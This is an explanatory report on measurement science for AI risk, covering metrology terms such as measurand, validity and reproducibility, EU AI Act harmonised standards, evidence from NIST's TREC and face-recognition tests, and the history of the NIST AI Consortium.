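# Measurement science for AI risk: shared terms, test evidence and operating limits in standards consortia

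## Measurement concepts and the bodies that set standards

AI measurement science is the study of methods for assessing what AI systems can do and what effects they have. This definition is close to the wording in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a blog post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Much of the field concerns risk, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice or how much a model could help someone break into a computer network. Standards bodies, government institutes and industry groups are trying to agree on common methods for such tests, so that a result from one laboratory means the same to another laboratory, a buyer or a regulator. They take most of their vocabulary from the older fields of metrology (the science of measurement) and educational and psychological testing.

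An invented case shows why they need it. Two laboratories test the same chatbot. Laboratory A reports that 3% of the answers were harmful, and Laboratory B reports 6%. Neither has made a mistake in its arithmetic. Any of these could explain the gap:

- Prompts. B may have asked more provocative questions, or asked them in more languages.
- The harness, which is the software around a model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, limits on attempts and scoring. Suppose each attempt carries an independent 3% chance of a harmful answer, and B's harness asks every question twice and records a failure if either answer is harmful. B's rate is then 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%.
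- The judge. Somebody has to decide which answers count as harmful, and often that somebody is another language model. If the true rate is 3% and B's judge wrongly flags 3% of the harmless answers, B reports 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03, which is again 5.9%.
- Sampling. With 200 questions each, the laboratories saw 6 and 12 harmful answers. The standard error of the difference is about 2.1 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points turns up by chance fairly often. With 2,000 questions each the standard error falls to about 0.65 points, and chance becomes a very poor explanation.
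- The model. The company may have changed the version behind the product name between the two tests.

The double attempt and the over-strict judge produce the same figure, so a reader who sees only the headline rate cannot tell which occurred.

### Measurand, construct and validity

A metrologist would first ask what each laboratory meant to measure. The standard reference is the *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), known as the VIM, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which eight international organisations run together. JCGM's online entry *2.3 measurand* defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured". Its example is a steel rod whose length at 20 °C is the measurand. At 23 °C the rod has a different length, so anyone measuring it at that temperature has to correct for the difference. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a commentary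 on the VIM's third edition, concludes that analysts must think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

To be a measurand, "harmful-answer rate" needs a fuller definition, such as the share of questions from a stated pool to which a stated version of the model, at its default settings and on a single attempt, gives an answer that a panel of three trained readers finds in breach of a written policy. Once the laboratories have written that down, they can see that B measured a different quantity by using a double attempt, rather than making an error. Physicists can convert the rod's length at one temperature into its length at another because they know how much steel expands per degree, but nobody has a coefficient that converts the chatbot's score under one set of prompts into its score under another.

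Even a well-specified measurand can fail to capture the property of interest. Harmfulness is a construct, an abstract property that people can measure only through indicators, as they do with reading ability or anxiety. Educational and psychological testers have worked with constructs for generations. Their central concept is validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures and supports the way its result is used. An arithmetic exam may measure arithmetic well but still be a very poor way to choose surgeons. Calling a test valid therefore requires saying what its result will be used for.

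AI evaluators have adopted the idea. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government institutes, advises evaluators to write an operational definition of the construct, acknowledge what the definition excludes and explain why the chosen tasks bear on it. It distinguishes construct validity (whether the test measures the concept) from external validity (whether results carry over from test conditions to real ones). If Laboratory A's questions were all blunt requests for weapons instructions, a low score would support a claim about blunt requests but would be weak evidence of how the chatbot would respond to a distressed teenager over an hour of conversation. Lane's *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2024), written for NIST, makes the same point about bias. A standard may define bias for every industry, but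 hiring, farming and law each need a separate argument that a particular measure captures it.

NAAIMES warns that once evaluators decide to grade by machine, they tend to drift towards constructs that machines can score easily and away from the ones they care about. This warning applies to the judge in the invented case. NAAIMES proposes checking the automated judge against human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

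### Why a mass is easier

The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as "a number and a reference". For a mass, the reference is the kilogram. The VIM treats the statement that an object has a mass of 0.1234 kg as an equation between the object's mass and 0.1234 times the kilogram. The kilogram is defined by fundamental constants of nature, so it is the same in every country.

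An ordinary laboratory links its weighings to the kilogram through a series of comparisons. It checks its balance against a reference weight, whose supplier checked that weight against a better one, and so on. This is traceability, which JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability* describes as a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". NIST has adopted that definition as policy and holds other organisations responsible for establishing the traceability of their own results. According to JCGM's notes to the definition, a traceable result may still contain mistakes or be too uncertain for the purpose at hand.

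The 6% is a quantity under the draft vocabulary, which describes ratios of counts as quantities "with the unit one". But it depends on a judge first classifying answers as harmful. The draft has a new chapter on properties that sort things into classes like this. It calls them nominal because they have no order, and refers to "examining" rather than measuring them. A five-step severity scale would be ordinal, meaning that a 4 is worse than a 2 but nobody can say that it is twice as bad. Laboratories have no agreed reference for checking either kind of label.

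Metrology offers a partial solution, because JCGM allows a measurement procedure to serve as the reference. Its list of quantities includes Rockwell C hardness, which is measured by pressing a diamond cone into steel under prescribed loads. Evaluators could likewise fix the prompts, the harness and the judge, and call the resulting score "harm according to procedure X". Two laboratories could then compare results. The score would lose some validity, though, because evaluators know much less about what a score on a fixed set of prompts implies for people who use the product than engineers know, from long experience, about what Rockwell numbers imply for a tool or a bearing. Contamination is another problem, and one that hardness tests do not have. A model that has trained on the test questions may well score better on them, as NAAIMES warns, without being any better on questions it has not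 seen.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and uncertainty

Suppose the two laboratories settle on one measurand. How closely should their results agree?

Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same team repeats the same test under the same conditions. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, with the repeats close together in time. If Laboratory A runs its test on three successive mornings and gets 3.0%, 3.2% and 2.9%, the spread is a measure of repeatability. Some spread is normal because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random.

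Reproducibility is agreement between results when different teams, tools or sites measure the same thing. Chemists sometimes call it "between-laboratory precision", according to *measurement reproducibility*, an entry in the dictionary of IUPAC, the international chemistry union. Results that agree within one laboratory may not agree between laboratories. A laboratory with an over-strict judge will get 6% every morning, but a laboratory with a different judge may not. JCGM therefore recommends that a specification state which conditions changed and which did not, as far as practical. Computer scientists often use "reproducibility" more loosely, to mean rerunning someone else's code and getting the same number, which is closer to what a metrologist calls repeatability.

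NAAIMES distinguishes between how a test generates answers and how it scores them. Scoring should always be comparable, but whether generation settings should be identical depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular prompt works better on one model than on another should hold prompts and settings constant. An evaluator who wants to know what each model is capable of may have good reason to use different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may understate what the other can do. A common method that fixed every prompt would therefore make some comparisons fairer and others less fair.

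Measurement uncertainty is the stated range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. More data narrows the range, but JCGM observes that even the most refined measurement cannot reduce it to a single value, because the definition of a measurand contains only a finite amount of detail. This "definitional uncertainty" is the smallest uncertainty a measurement can achieve. It is usually negligible for the length of a rod but probably large for harmfulness. If two careful readers of the same policy arrive at harmfulness rates of 3% and 5%, extra test questions will make each reader's figure more precise but will not reduce the difference between them.

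Metrologists are also still debating how to define measurement uncertainty. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a proposal to define it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 people gave their opinion at a webinar in July 2025. Two thirds were in favour, but half also said they needed more justification, and the drafters kept the old definition. The minutes also report that JCGM's uncertainty group concluded from a workshop on AI in November 2025 that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

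### Guidelines, benchmarks, standards and laws

The word "standard" is ambiguous in this field. People who calibrate balances may use it for a physical object, such as a reference weight, while standards committees use it for a document. These documents differ greatly in who agreed to them and whom they bind.

A guideline is advice from its publisher that an evaluator may ignore without breaking any rule. The NAAIMES document is a guideline that builds on NIST AI 800-2, a NIST draft on the same subject. It covers only existing automated tests and leaves out how to build new ones and how to interpret the results.

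A benchmark is a set of test items with a scoring method. Unlike a guideline, it is a test that evaluators can run. A benchmark can become popular without any committee's approval. It can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them.

A consensus standard is a document agreed through the formal procedure of a standards body. The VIM is going through such a procedure. The national members of ISO and IEC, the two principal international standards organisations, could vote on the draft fourth edition from 21 April to 14 July 2026, after its drafters had answered more than 750 comments on an earlier version. According to the cover of the ISO/IEC draft, nobody may refer to it as an international standard before publication. These steps take time, and Lane notes that companies can market an AI technology well before any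 standard for it exists. She also describes US standards as voluntary and led by industry, and quotes NIST's finding that most standards organisations do not track what their finished standards achieve.

A legal requirement comes from a legislature or regulator, and ignoring it has legal consequences. A voluntary standard can also become binding if a law or contract invokes it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models falls between the two, because companies choose whether to sign it as a way of showing that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (roughly, that the result is not an artefact of the test), external validity and reproducibility. These three textbook measurement terms therefore already carry some legal weight in Europe.

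### Who does what

NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, maintains the country's reference standards for physical measurement. In AI, it does research, runs tests and writes guidelines, but has no power to regulate. Its AI overview page, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title by 30 September 2026, after a federal order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in government documents. The abbreviation could cause confusion because metrologists use SI for the International System of Units.

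In its original call for members of the NIST AI Consortium, NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to sign research agreements and contribute expertise, models, data or laboratory space. The consortium was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026, when NIST removed "safety" from the name (The National, 2026).

The NIST centre that evaluates frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to NIST's page of that title. The first duties listed there match almost word for word those that SSTI, a US innovation-policy organisation, reported in 2025. The centre is industry's main contact in government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified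 evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a stated focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors. It must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. Foreign laboratories may reasonably keep that in mind when the centre proposes a common method, even if the method is sound.

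ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, whose voting members are countries. US companies, agencies and universities settle the American position in a national committee, INCITS/AI, before it goes to SC 42.

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 does the corresponding work for Europe, drafting standards that support the AI Act. These standards can matter more legally, because once the European Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

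MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks. It became known for tests of computing speed and now also has a safety benchmark, AILuminate. It can publish a benchmark without waiting for national delegations to vote.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) joins government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was renamed at a 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the UK became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT). Members completed the network's first best-practice document, on automated evaluation, around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. They plan to cover systems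 that act on their own over many steps next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

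## Why standards bodies want common test methods

Standards bodies justify much of their AI work by citing the needs of buyers, exporters and regulators. Those needs are real, but there is much less evidence that AI standards meet them.

### Comparing, buying and exporting

Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, repeats a reason from NIST's plan for international work on AI standards. If organisations evaluate their systems in comparable ways, developers, customers and the people the systems affect can have more confidence in them. Suppose a bank is choosing between two chatbots. A supplier that picks its own prompts and judge will tend to pick ones that favour its product, and the bank cannot correct for this because it does not know what the supplier tried and dropped.

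Common test methods matter to governments because they buy on a large scale. In March 2026 CAISI, NIST's centre for evaluating frontier models, signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for US federal agencies. GSA operates USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare AI tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists CAISI's contributions as evaluation methods for the platform, guidelines for assessing systems before deployment, and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA wants "clearer, more consistent ways to test" systems before agencies use them, and hopes to lower costs and avoid duplicated effort, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*.

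If twenty agencies are considering the same model, one good shared test costs less than twenty separate ones. But NIST also wants each agency to measure performance in line with its own mission, and a model that summarises tax guidance well may answer veterans' questions about medication poorly. So agencies can probably share a procedure for building and scoring tests more safely than they can share the scores.

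Exporters also want to avoid duplication. Lane cites the World Trade Organization's argument that a widely adopted standard saves money along a supply chain, because a company can design its product and demonstrate conformity once. Small firms have the most to gain. In the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament asked for further standards on AI inside regulated products, partly to prevent unnecessary repeat testing. Lane also warns that governments can use technical standards as trade barriers. For example, a country could require a benchmark in a language that only its own models handle well.

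### The presumption of conformity in Europe

European companies also have a legal reason to want common test methods. The AI Act sets out general duties for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That wording doesn't tell a provider which test to run or what score is good enough.

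Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their joint committee JTC 21 drafts it. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft during the Enquiry, and normally vote again in a Formal Vote. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, after publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, which gives providers who follow it the presumption of conformity. A provider may still comply in some other way, but must then show compliance without that presumption.

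EN 18286 is the first standard to be cited under the EU AI Act. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers a company's governance, documentation and control of a system over its life cycle. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, however, ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the AI system itself. The first standard therefore mainly covers how a company manages its work, not the requirements that a test result could help to satisfy.

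Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*, a summary from Luxembourg, reports 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. Some of the published documents are technical reports, and one sets out the competences of professional AI ethicists. The status of the standards that matter most for the Act is as follows.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, and in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
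| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
| prEN 18229-1 | Trustworthiness framework, part 1 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | At Enquiry since May 2026, with publication forecast for January 2027 |

JTC 21 is well behind schedule. The Commission's original request, made in May 2023, set a deadline of April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The cybersecurity draft reached its Enquiry more than eight months after the due date listed in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*.

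In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that JTC 21 could skip the Formal Vote whenever the Enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. When JTC 21 skips the Formal Vote, it leaves comments from the Enquiry for the next version of the standard.

Legislators then postponed most high-risk duties for companies. For systems in listed uses such as hiring, the amending law moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

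Late standards were one of several official reasons for the delay. In the recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that explains the new dates, legislators also blamed missing guidance and member states that had been slow to set up national authorities. In an earlier recital, they wrote that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The recitals don't show whether the original date would have held if the standards had been on time. People who apply for jobs through high-risk systems will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections, partly because a technical committee missed its deadline.

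General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a separate part of the Act. The amending law's recitals state that the Code of Practice for these models gives no presumption of conformity.

### What an auditor would measure against

An assessor can use EN 18286 to check, clause by clause, whether a European company's quality system includes procedures for testing and whether staff follow them and keep records. The two laboratories in the invented case could both pass such an assessment and still report 3% and 6%, because neither would have to change its prompts or its judge. The Act also gives outside assessors a narrow role. According to the Council's text, biometric systems are the only listed use that currently requires one, so providers of hiring software assess themselves.

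Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Some of this work needs little new science. An auditor can look for evidence that a developer's staff kept its written safety commitments, much as a financial auditor examines internal controls. But one developer might promise to halt at a level of risk that another treats as routine, and both could receive clean reports.

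An auditor would need an agreed test method to judge whether a developer's tests would detect a dangerous capability. JTC 21 is writing its drafts for other kinds of system, so they offer little help.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so its auditors would presumably start from each company's own controls. If each company were audited against a different set of controls, the public would learn something about each one but very little about which runs the greatest risk.

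Federal purchasers are in an easier position because an agency can write its criterion into the contract. If the contract specifies the model version, the questions, the number of attempts and the maximum error rate, an auditor can check whether the model meets the criterion. The criterion may be badly chosen, but everyone can see what it is.

### Measuring whether standards help

All these arrangements assume that standards do some good. Lane acknowledges that no formal or shared method exists for measuring how the development of AI standards affects innovation or trust. She found very little earlier work on whether standards in any field achieve their goals. She also quotes NIST's observation that relatively few projects of SC 42, the international AI standards committee, have focused on measurement, and that none measures the effects of deployed AI on society.

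Later in the same report, however, Lane writes that consensus standards developed with their eventual users "inevitably increase innovation and greater trust". She offers no evidence for this claim, though it is the kind her method is supposed to test. NIST published the report as a contractor's work, with a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the agency's views.

The method comes from the evaluation of social and medical programmes. Evaluators first write down a theory of change, the steps by which the standard should have its effect. Experts contribute time, a committee turns their contributions into a document, organisations adopt the document, and some larger goal follows, such as fewer errors or faster innovation. Counting meetings and publications covers only the early steps. Evaluators then estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the standard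 or with a different one.

Lane's running example is entity resolution, working out whether records in different files refer to the same person or thing. A hospital may list a patient by name and birthdate, a laboratory by code, and an insurer by social security number. Two files of 100 rows each have 10,000 possible pairs, and two files of a million rows each have a trillion, so organisations increasingly use AI to match records. The software can merge two patients into one or split one patient into two, and reducing one error often increases the other. Lane suggests that a standard could give organisations a common way to report which performance measure they chose, why, and under what constraints.

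Suppose, using invented figures, that the error rate at hospitals that adopt such a standard falls from 8% to 5% over a year. At similar hospitals that do not adopt it, the rate falls from 8% to 6% because the software is improving everywhere. The estimated effect of the standard is the difference between the two drops, 3 points minus 2, or 1 percentage point. Economists call this calculation difference in differences.

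Even the remaining point may not be due to the standard. Hospitals choose whether to adopt it, and those with good data teams are more likely both to adopt it and to improve without it. In the 2024 draft of her report, Lane raised the same problem with LEED, a certification scheme for green buildings. Companies that helped write the LEED standards and adopted them early were probably unusual to begin with, so simply comparing them with other companies would exaggerate the standards' effect.

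Lane lists several ways to reduce this problem:

- Matching pairs each adopter with a non-adopter that resembles it.
- Regression discontinuity compares organisations just above and just below a cut-off for eligibility.
- Synthetic controls blend several non-adopters into an artificial comparison group.
- A randomised trial would deal with self-selection directly, but Lane warns that trials can be extremely expensive.

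All of these designs are hard to apply to frontier AI. Very few companies build the most capable models, and Lane lists having too few cases among the reasons an evaluation may be impossible. The worst harms are also rare, so a study might record none among either adopters or non-adopters, which would reveal almost nothing about the standard. Benefits may also be slow to appear. Lane cites research on agricultural investment in which returns most often took 11 to 20 years to arrive, and few people would expect a test for today's chatbots to be in use that long.

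She therefore suggests tracking early outcomes, mainly adoption, through purchases, downloads, citations and surveys. These measures are practical, but an organisation can download a standard and follow it fully without becoming safer. At the time of the report, nobody had applied the full approach to an AI standard.

### Evidence from TREC and face recognition

NIST has run shared tests of software for decades, and two of its programmes offer some retrospective evidence about common test methods. Both gave competing groups a common method, which is what advocates of AI test standards want, although neither programme is a consensus standard.

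In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992, NIST gives every participating group the same documents and search topics, and each group returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST pools the top results, has assessors judge which documents are relevant, and scores all the groups against those judgements. Before TREC, few researchers had access to a large collection, and groups that used different collections could not easily compare results.

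*Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood, Link and colleagues, 2010) estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners spent on TREC brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. It also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. These estimates rely heavily on surveys, and people who have built careers on a shared resource may overstate its value.

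*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) compared different assessors' judgements of the same TREC search results. Where at least one of two assessors called a document relevant, they agreed less than half the time. Yet the ranking of the search systems hardly changed when Voorhees rescored them with different assessors' judgements. This suggests that a shared test can show which of two systems is better even if its absolute scores depend on who did the judging. A ranking would be enough for a buyer choosing between chatbots, but a regulator who wants to know whether a harmful-answer rate is below 1% needs a reliable absolute score.

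In the face-recognition vendor tests, companies submit software to NIST, which runs it on photographs they have not seen. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, reported that the best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. This twentyfold improvement comes from a before-and-after comparison of the sort that Lane warns against. The NIST team attributed the gains to deep neural networks, which were transforming image recognition regardless of the vendor tests. NIST's tests documented the progress very well, but it is unknown how much of it they caused.

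*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019), a later report by the same team, is more relevant to risk. The team tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others. A buyer looking only at overall accuracy would have missed this. The common test method also allowed the team to show that the gap varied widely between suppliers, so a buyer could choose one with a smaller gap.

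These programmes are good evidence that common tests help people compare products and find faults in them, but weaker evidence that such tests would reduce AI risk. Two photographs either show the same person or they do not, whereas careful readers can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Face-recognition software also does a fairly narrow job, while users may ask a chatbot for anything. The TREC economists counted gains to research and searching, not avoided harms.

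### The case against standardising early

Critics of early standardisation can point first to how long standards take. EN 18286 covers quality management, a much more settled subject than AI testing, yet it was cited nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request. A chatbot test fixed in May 2023 would predate most of today's systems for carrying out long tasks. Lane also mentions that organisations may ignore a standard because it arrived too late for the technology.

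A weak test could also do more damage as a standard than as an ordinary benchmark. Researchers can abandon a benchmark once models have saturated it. But if the law presumes that a company has done enough by passing a standard test, the company has less reason to pay for a better one. The shortened European procedure adds to this danger because a flaw that a reviewer identifies during the Enquiry can remain in the published standard.

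Drafting standards takes months of expert time, which large companies can spare more easily than charities or small firms can. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the October 2025 package included a request for JTC 21 to finish its texts in small groups of "already active experts". This is a sensible way to finish a late document, but it does little to bring in people who were missing from the start. A complainant has taken concerns about transparency and the mix of experts in JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman.

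Supporters of standards fairly answer the complaint about incumbents by pointing out that the lack of a standard doesn't reduce large developers' influence, because each then chooses its own tests and decides which results to publish. A committee at least has rules and a comment period, and NIST has tried to widen participation by taking public input on preliminary drafts before a committee starts work. Waiting also has drawbacks, because Illinois auditors will need criteria in 2028 even if the science isn't ready.

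Frozen tests are partly avoidable. ISO/IEC 19795-1, an international standard for testing biometric systems, sets out how to design a test and report error rates without prescribing a fixed set of photographs, so NIST can replace its images and keep reporting the same kinds of error. AI evaluators could likewise standardise definitions, procedures and reporting while leaving the test questions open to change.

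The drawback of this reply is that the less a standard prescribes, the less comparable its results are. A rule that only required laboratories to document their methods would have left the 3% and the 6% unchanged. But both laboratories would have had to disclose their prompts, their judge and their number of attempts, so a reader could have worked out why the results differed. For AI risk, it is reasonable to standardise this disclosure now and set pass marks only after somebody has shown that they track real harm.

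## What the NIST AI Consortium has published

NIST set up its AI consortium so that the companies, universities and charities that would use common test methods could help develop them. Three years after the first call for members, a good deal of information about who joined and what NIST planned is public, but very little of the members' work is.

### The first call and the five working groups

*Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the NIST notice of 2 November that opened the consortium to applicants, lists nine tasks. They include developing benchmarks for AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm, and writing guidance on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Others are to develop tools for authenticating digital content and to set out the skills that people who test AI should have. NIST also promised that the work would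 be "open and transparent".

NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, and the consortium had over 200 members when Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced it on 8 February. The first member list (NIST, 2024) included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, along with banks, hospitals, the New York Public Library and a seed company. These members could tell NIST what different users need from a test, although a seed company and a frontier AI developer probably have few tests in common.

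Membership had passed 280 by June 2024, when NIST's chief AI adviser, Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*, listed five working groups:

- risk management for generative AI
- synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound or video made by AI
- capability evaluations
- red-teaming
- safety and security

Tabassi's slides describe the groups as a way to carry out parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order gave NIST deadlines between June 2024 and January 2025, so NIST was responsible for the documents and the consortium's role was to help. NIST had already released four drafts for public comment in April 2024, including a guide to the risks of generative AI and a report on synthetic content. The consortium had launched only two months earlier, so its members probably had little part in those drafts.

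### What NIST wrote and what members wrote

NIST's main guidance on misuse from this period is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that someone could also use to do serious harm. The US AI Safety Institute, then NIST's centre for testing frontier models, published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, and invited public comments.

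The guidelines set out what a developer should do at each stage of a model's life. Before building the model, the developer identifies who might misuse it and for what purpose, and estimates how capable it will be. The developer then plans how to manage the risk and protect the model from theft. Before release, the developer measures the risk and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. After release, the developer watches for misuse and publishes information about what it has done. The second draft has more detail on evaluation methods and on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

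This advice is sensible, but it would not have removed the difference between the two laboratories in the invented case, because a developer can follow 800-1 and still design its own test.

Anyone, including consortium members, could comment on the drafts, and NIST staff decided which comments to accept. The guidelines are therefore good evidence of NIST's views after consultation, but much weaker evidence of what 280 organisations would have agreed to.

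NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* is the fullest public account of the members' own work. It describes a meeting at the University of Maryland in December 2024, by which time the consortium had more than 290 members. Some of them presented findings on a voluntary reporting template that organisations could use to share data and analysis about how they manage the risks of generative AI. The template was designed to go with the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which applies NIST's general framework for AI risk to generative systems.

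Members also presented work on evaluating whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They shared lessons on assessing what a model can do, working out who might misuse it and how, and designing the evaluation. A third presentation covered safeguards against deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as a service.

NIST's account has one sentence on each of these subjects, which is too little to judge any of them by. A reporting template could make test results much easier to compare if it required the model version, the harness and the error rate of the judge, but it would help very little if companies only had to report whether they had tested their models. NIST's sentence doesn't specify which kind of template the members had in mind. Similarly, NIST names the three areas in which the chemical and biological work had produced "key takeaways", but doesn't say what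 the takeaways were.

NIST may have good reason to keep some of the chemical and biological work private, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. This reason doesn't apply to a blank reporting form.

FedScoop's May 2026 news report *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* concluded that it was unclear what the consortium had been doing, and said NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly overstated, because NIST had described the 2024 meeting and named the working groups. But FedScoop is right in substance, because a few paragraphs about one meeting don't allow an outsider to check a method, reuse it or find fault with it.

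The members' advice may still have improved NIST's documents in ways that readers can't see. Outsiders can't estimate how much, because they don't know what NIST would have written without it.

### The reorganisation of May 2026

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the mandate the five working groups had served. That March, NIST sent members a revised agreement. *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, EMEA Tribune's repost of a WIRED story, reported that the new version no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and that NIST instead asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". NIST had also removed work on labelling synthetic content and tracking its origin. The earlier agreement had encouraged technical work to find and fix discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth,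 according to another repost, *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*.

The consortium was still closed to new applicants in June 2025, when NIST last updated its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). FedScoop described the announcement of 29 May 2026 as the first news of the consortium in some time.

In that announcement, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, which includes promoting the use of American AI. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) gives the legal and political basis as a 2020 act of Congress on AI research, a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

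Six task groups replaced the five working groups.

| Task group | What NIST has promised |
|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | A preliminary standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, for a standards body to take over |
| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | Support for a tool kit that assesses risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA programme |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | An ordering, by priority, of the gaps and open questions in evaluation science |
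| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Exploration of remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on new ways to measure and evaluate AI in this field |

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a draft standard, a tool kit or a set of templates exists, and a laboratory can try it out. It is harder to tell when a group has finished exploring remedies or sharing insights. The evaluation methods group works on the subject closest to the problem of the two laboratories, but NIST has asked it only to identify and rank the open questions. That is a reasonable first step in an unsettled field, but it means that none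 of the six groups has publicly committed to making two laboratories' results agree.

BENGAL is meant for a narrower group of users than the others. NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and its stated goal is to let analysts use language models with confidence. Leaked secrets and bad reasoning would harm other users too, so the results could be useful elsewhere if NIST publishes them.

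It is also unclear how active the consortium was when NIST reorganised it. In the May notice, NIST described the consortium's research activities as "ongoing". Two months later, NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs* that it expected them to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. NIST also said it was "restarting" the chemical and biological group, so at least that group had stopped.

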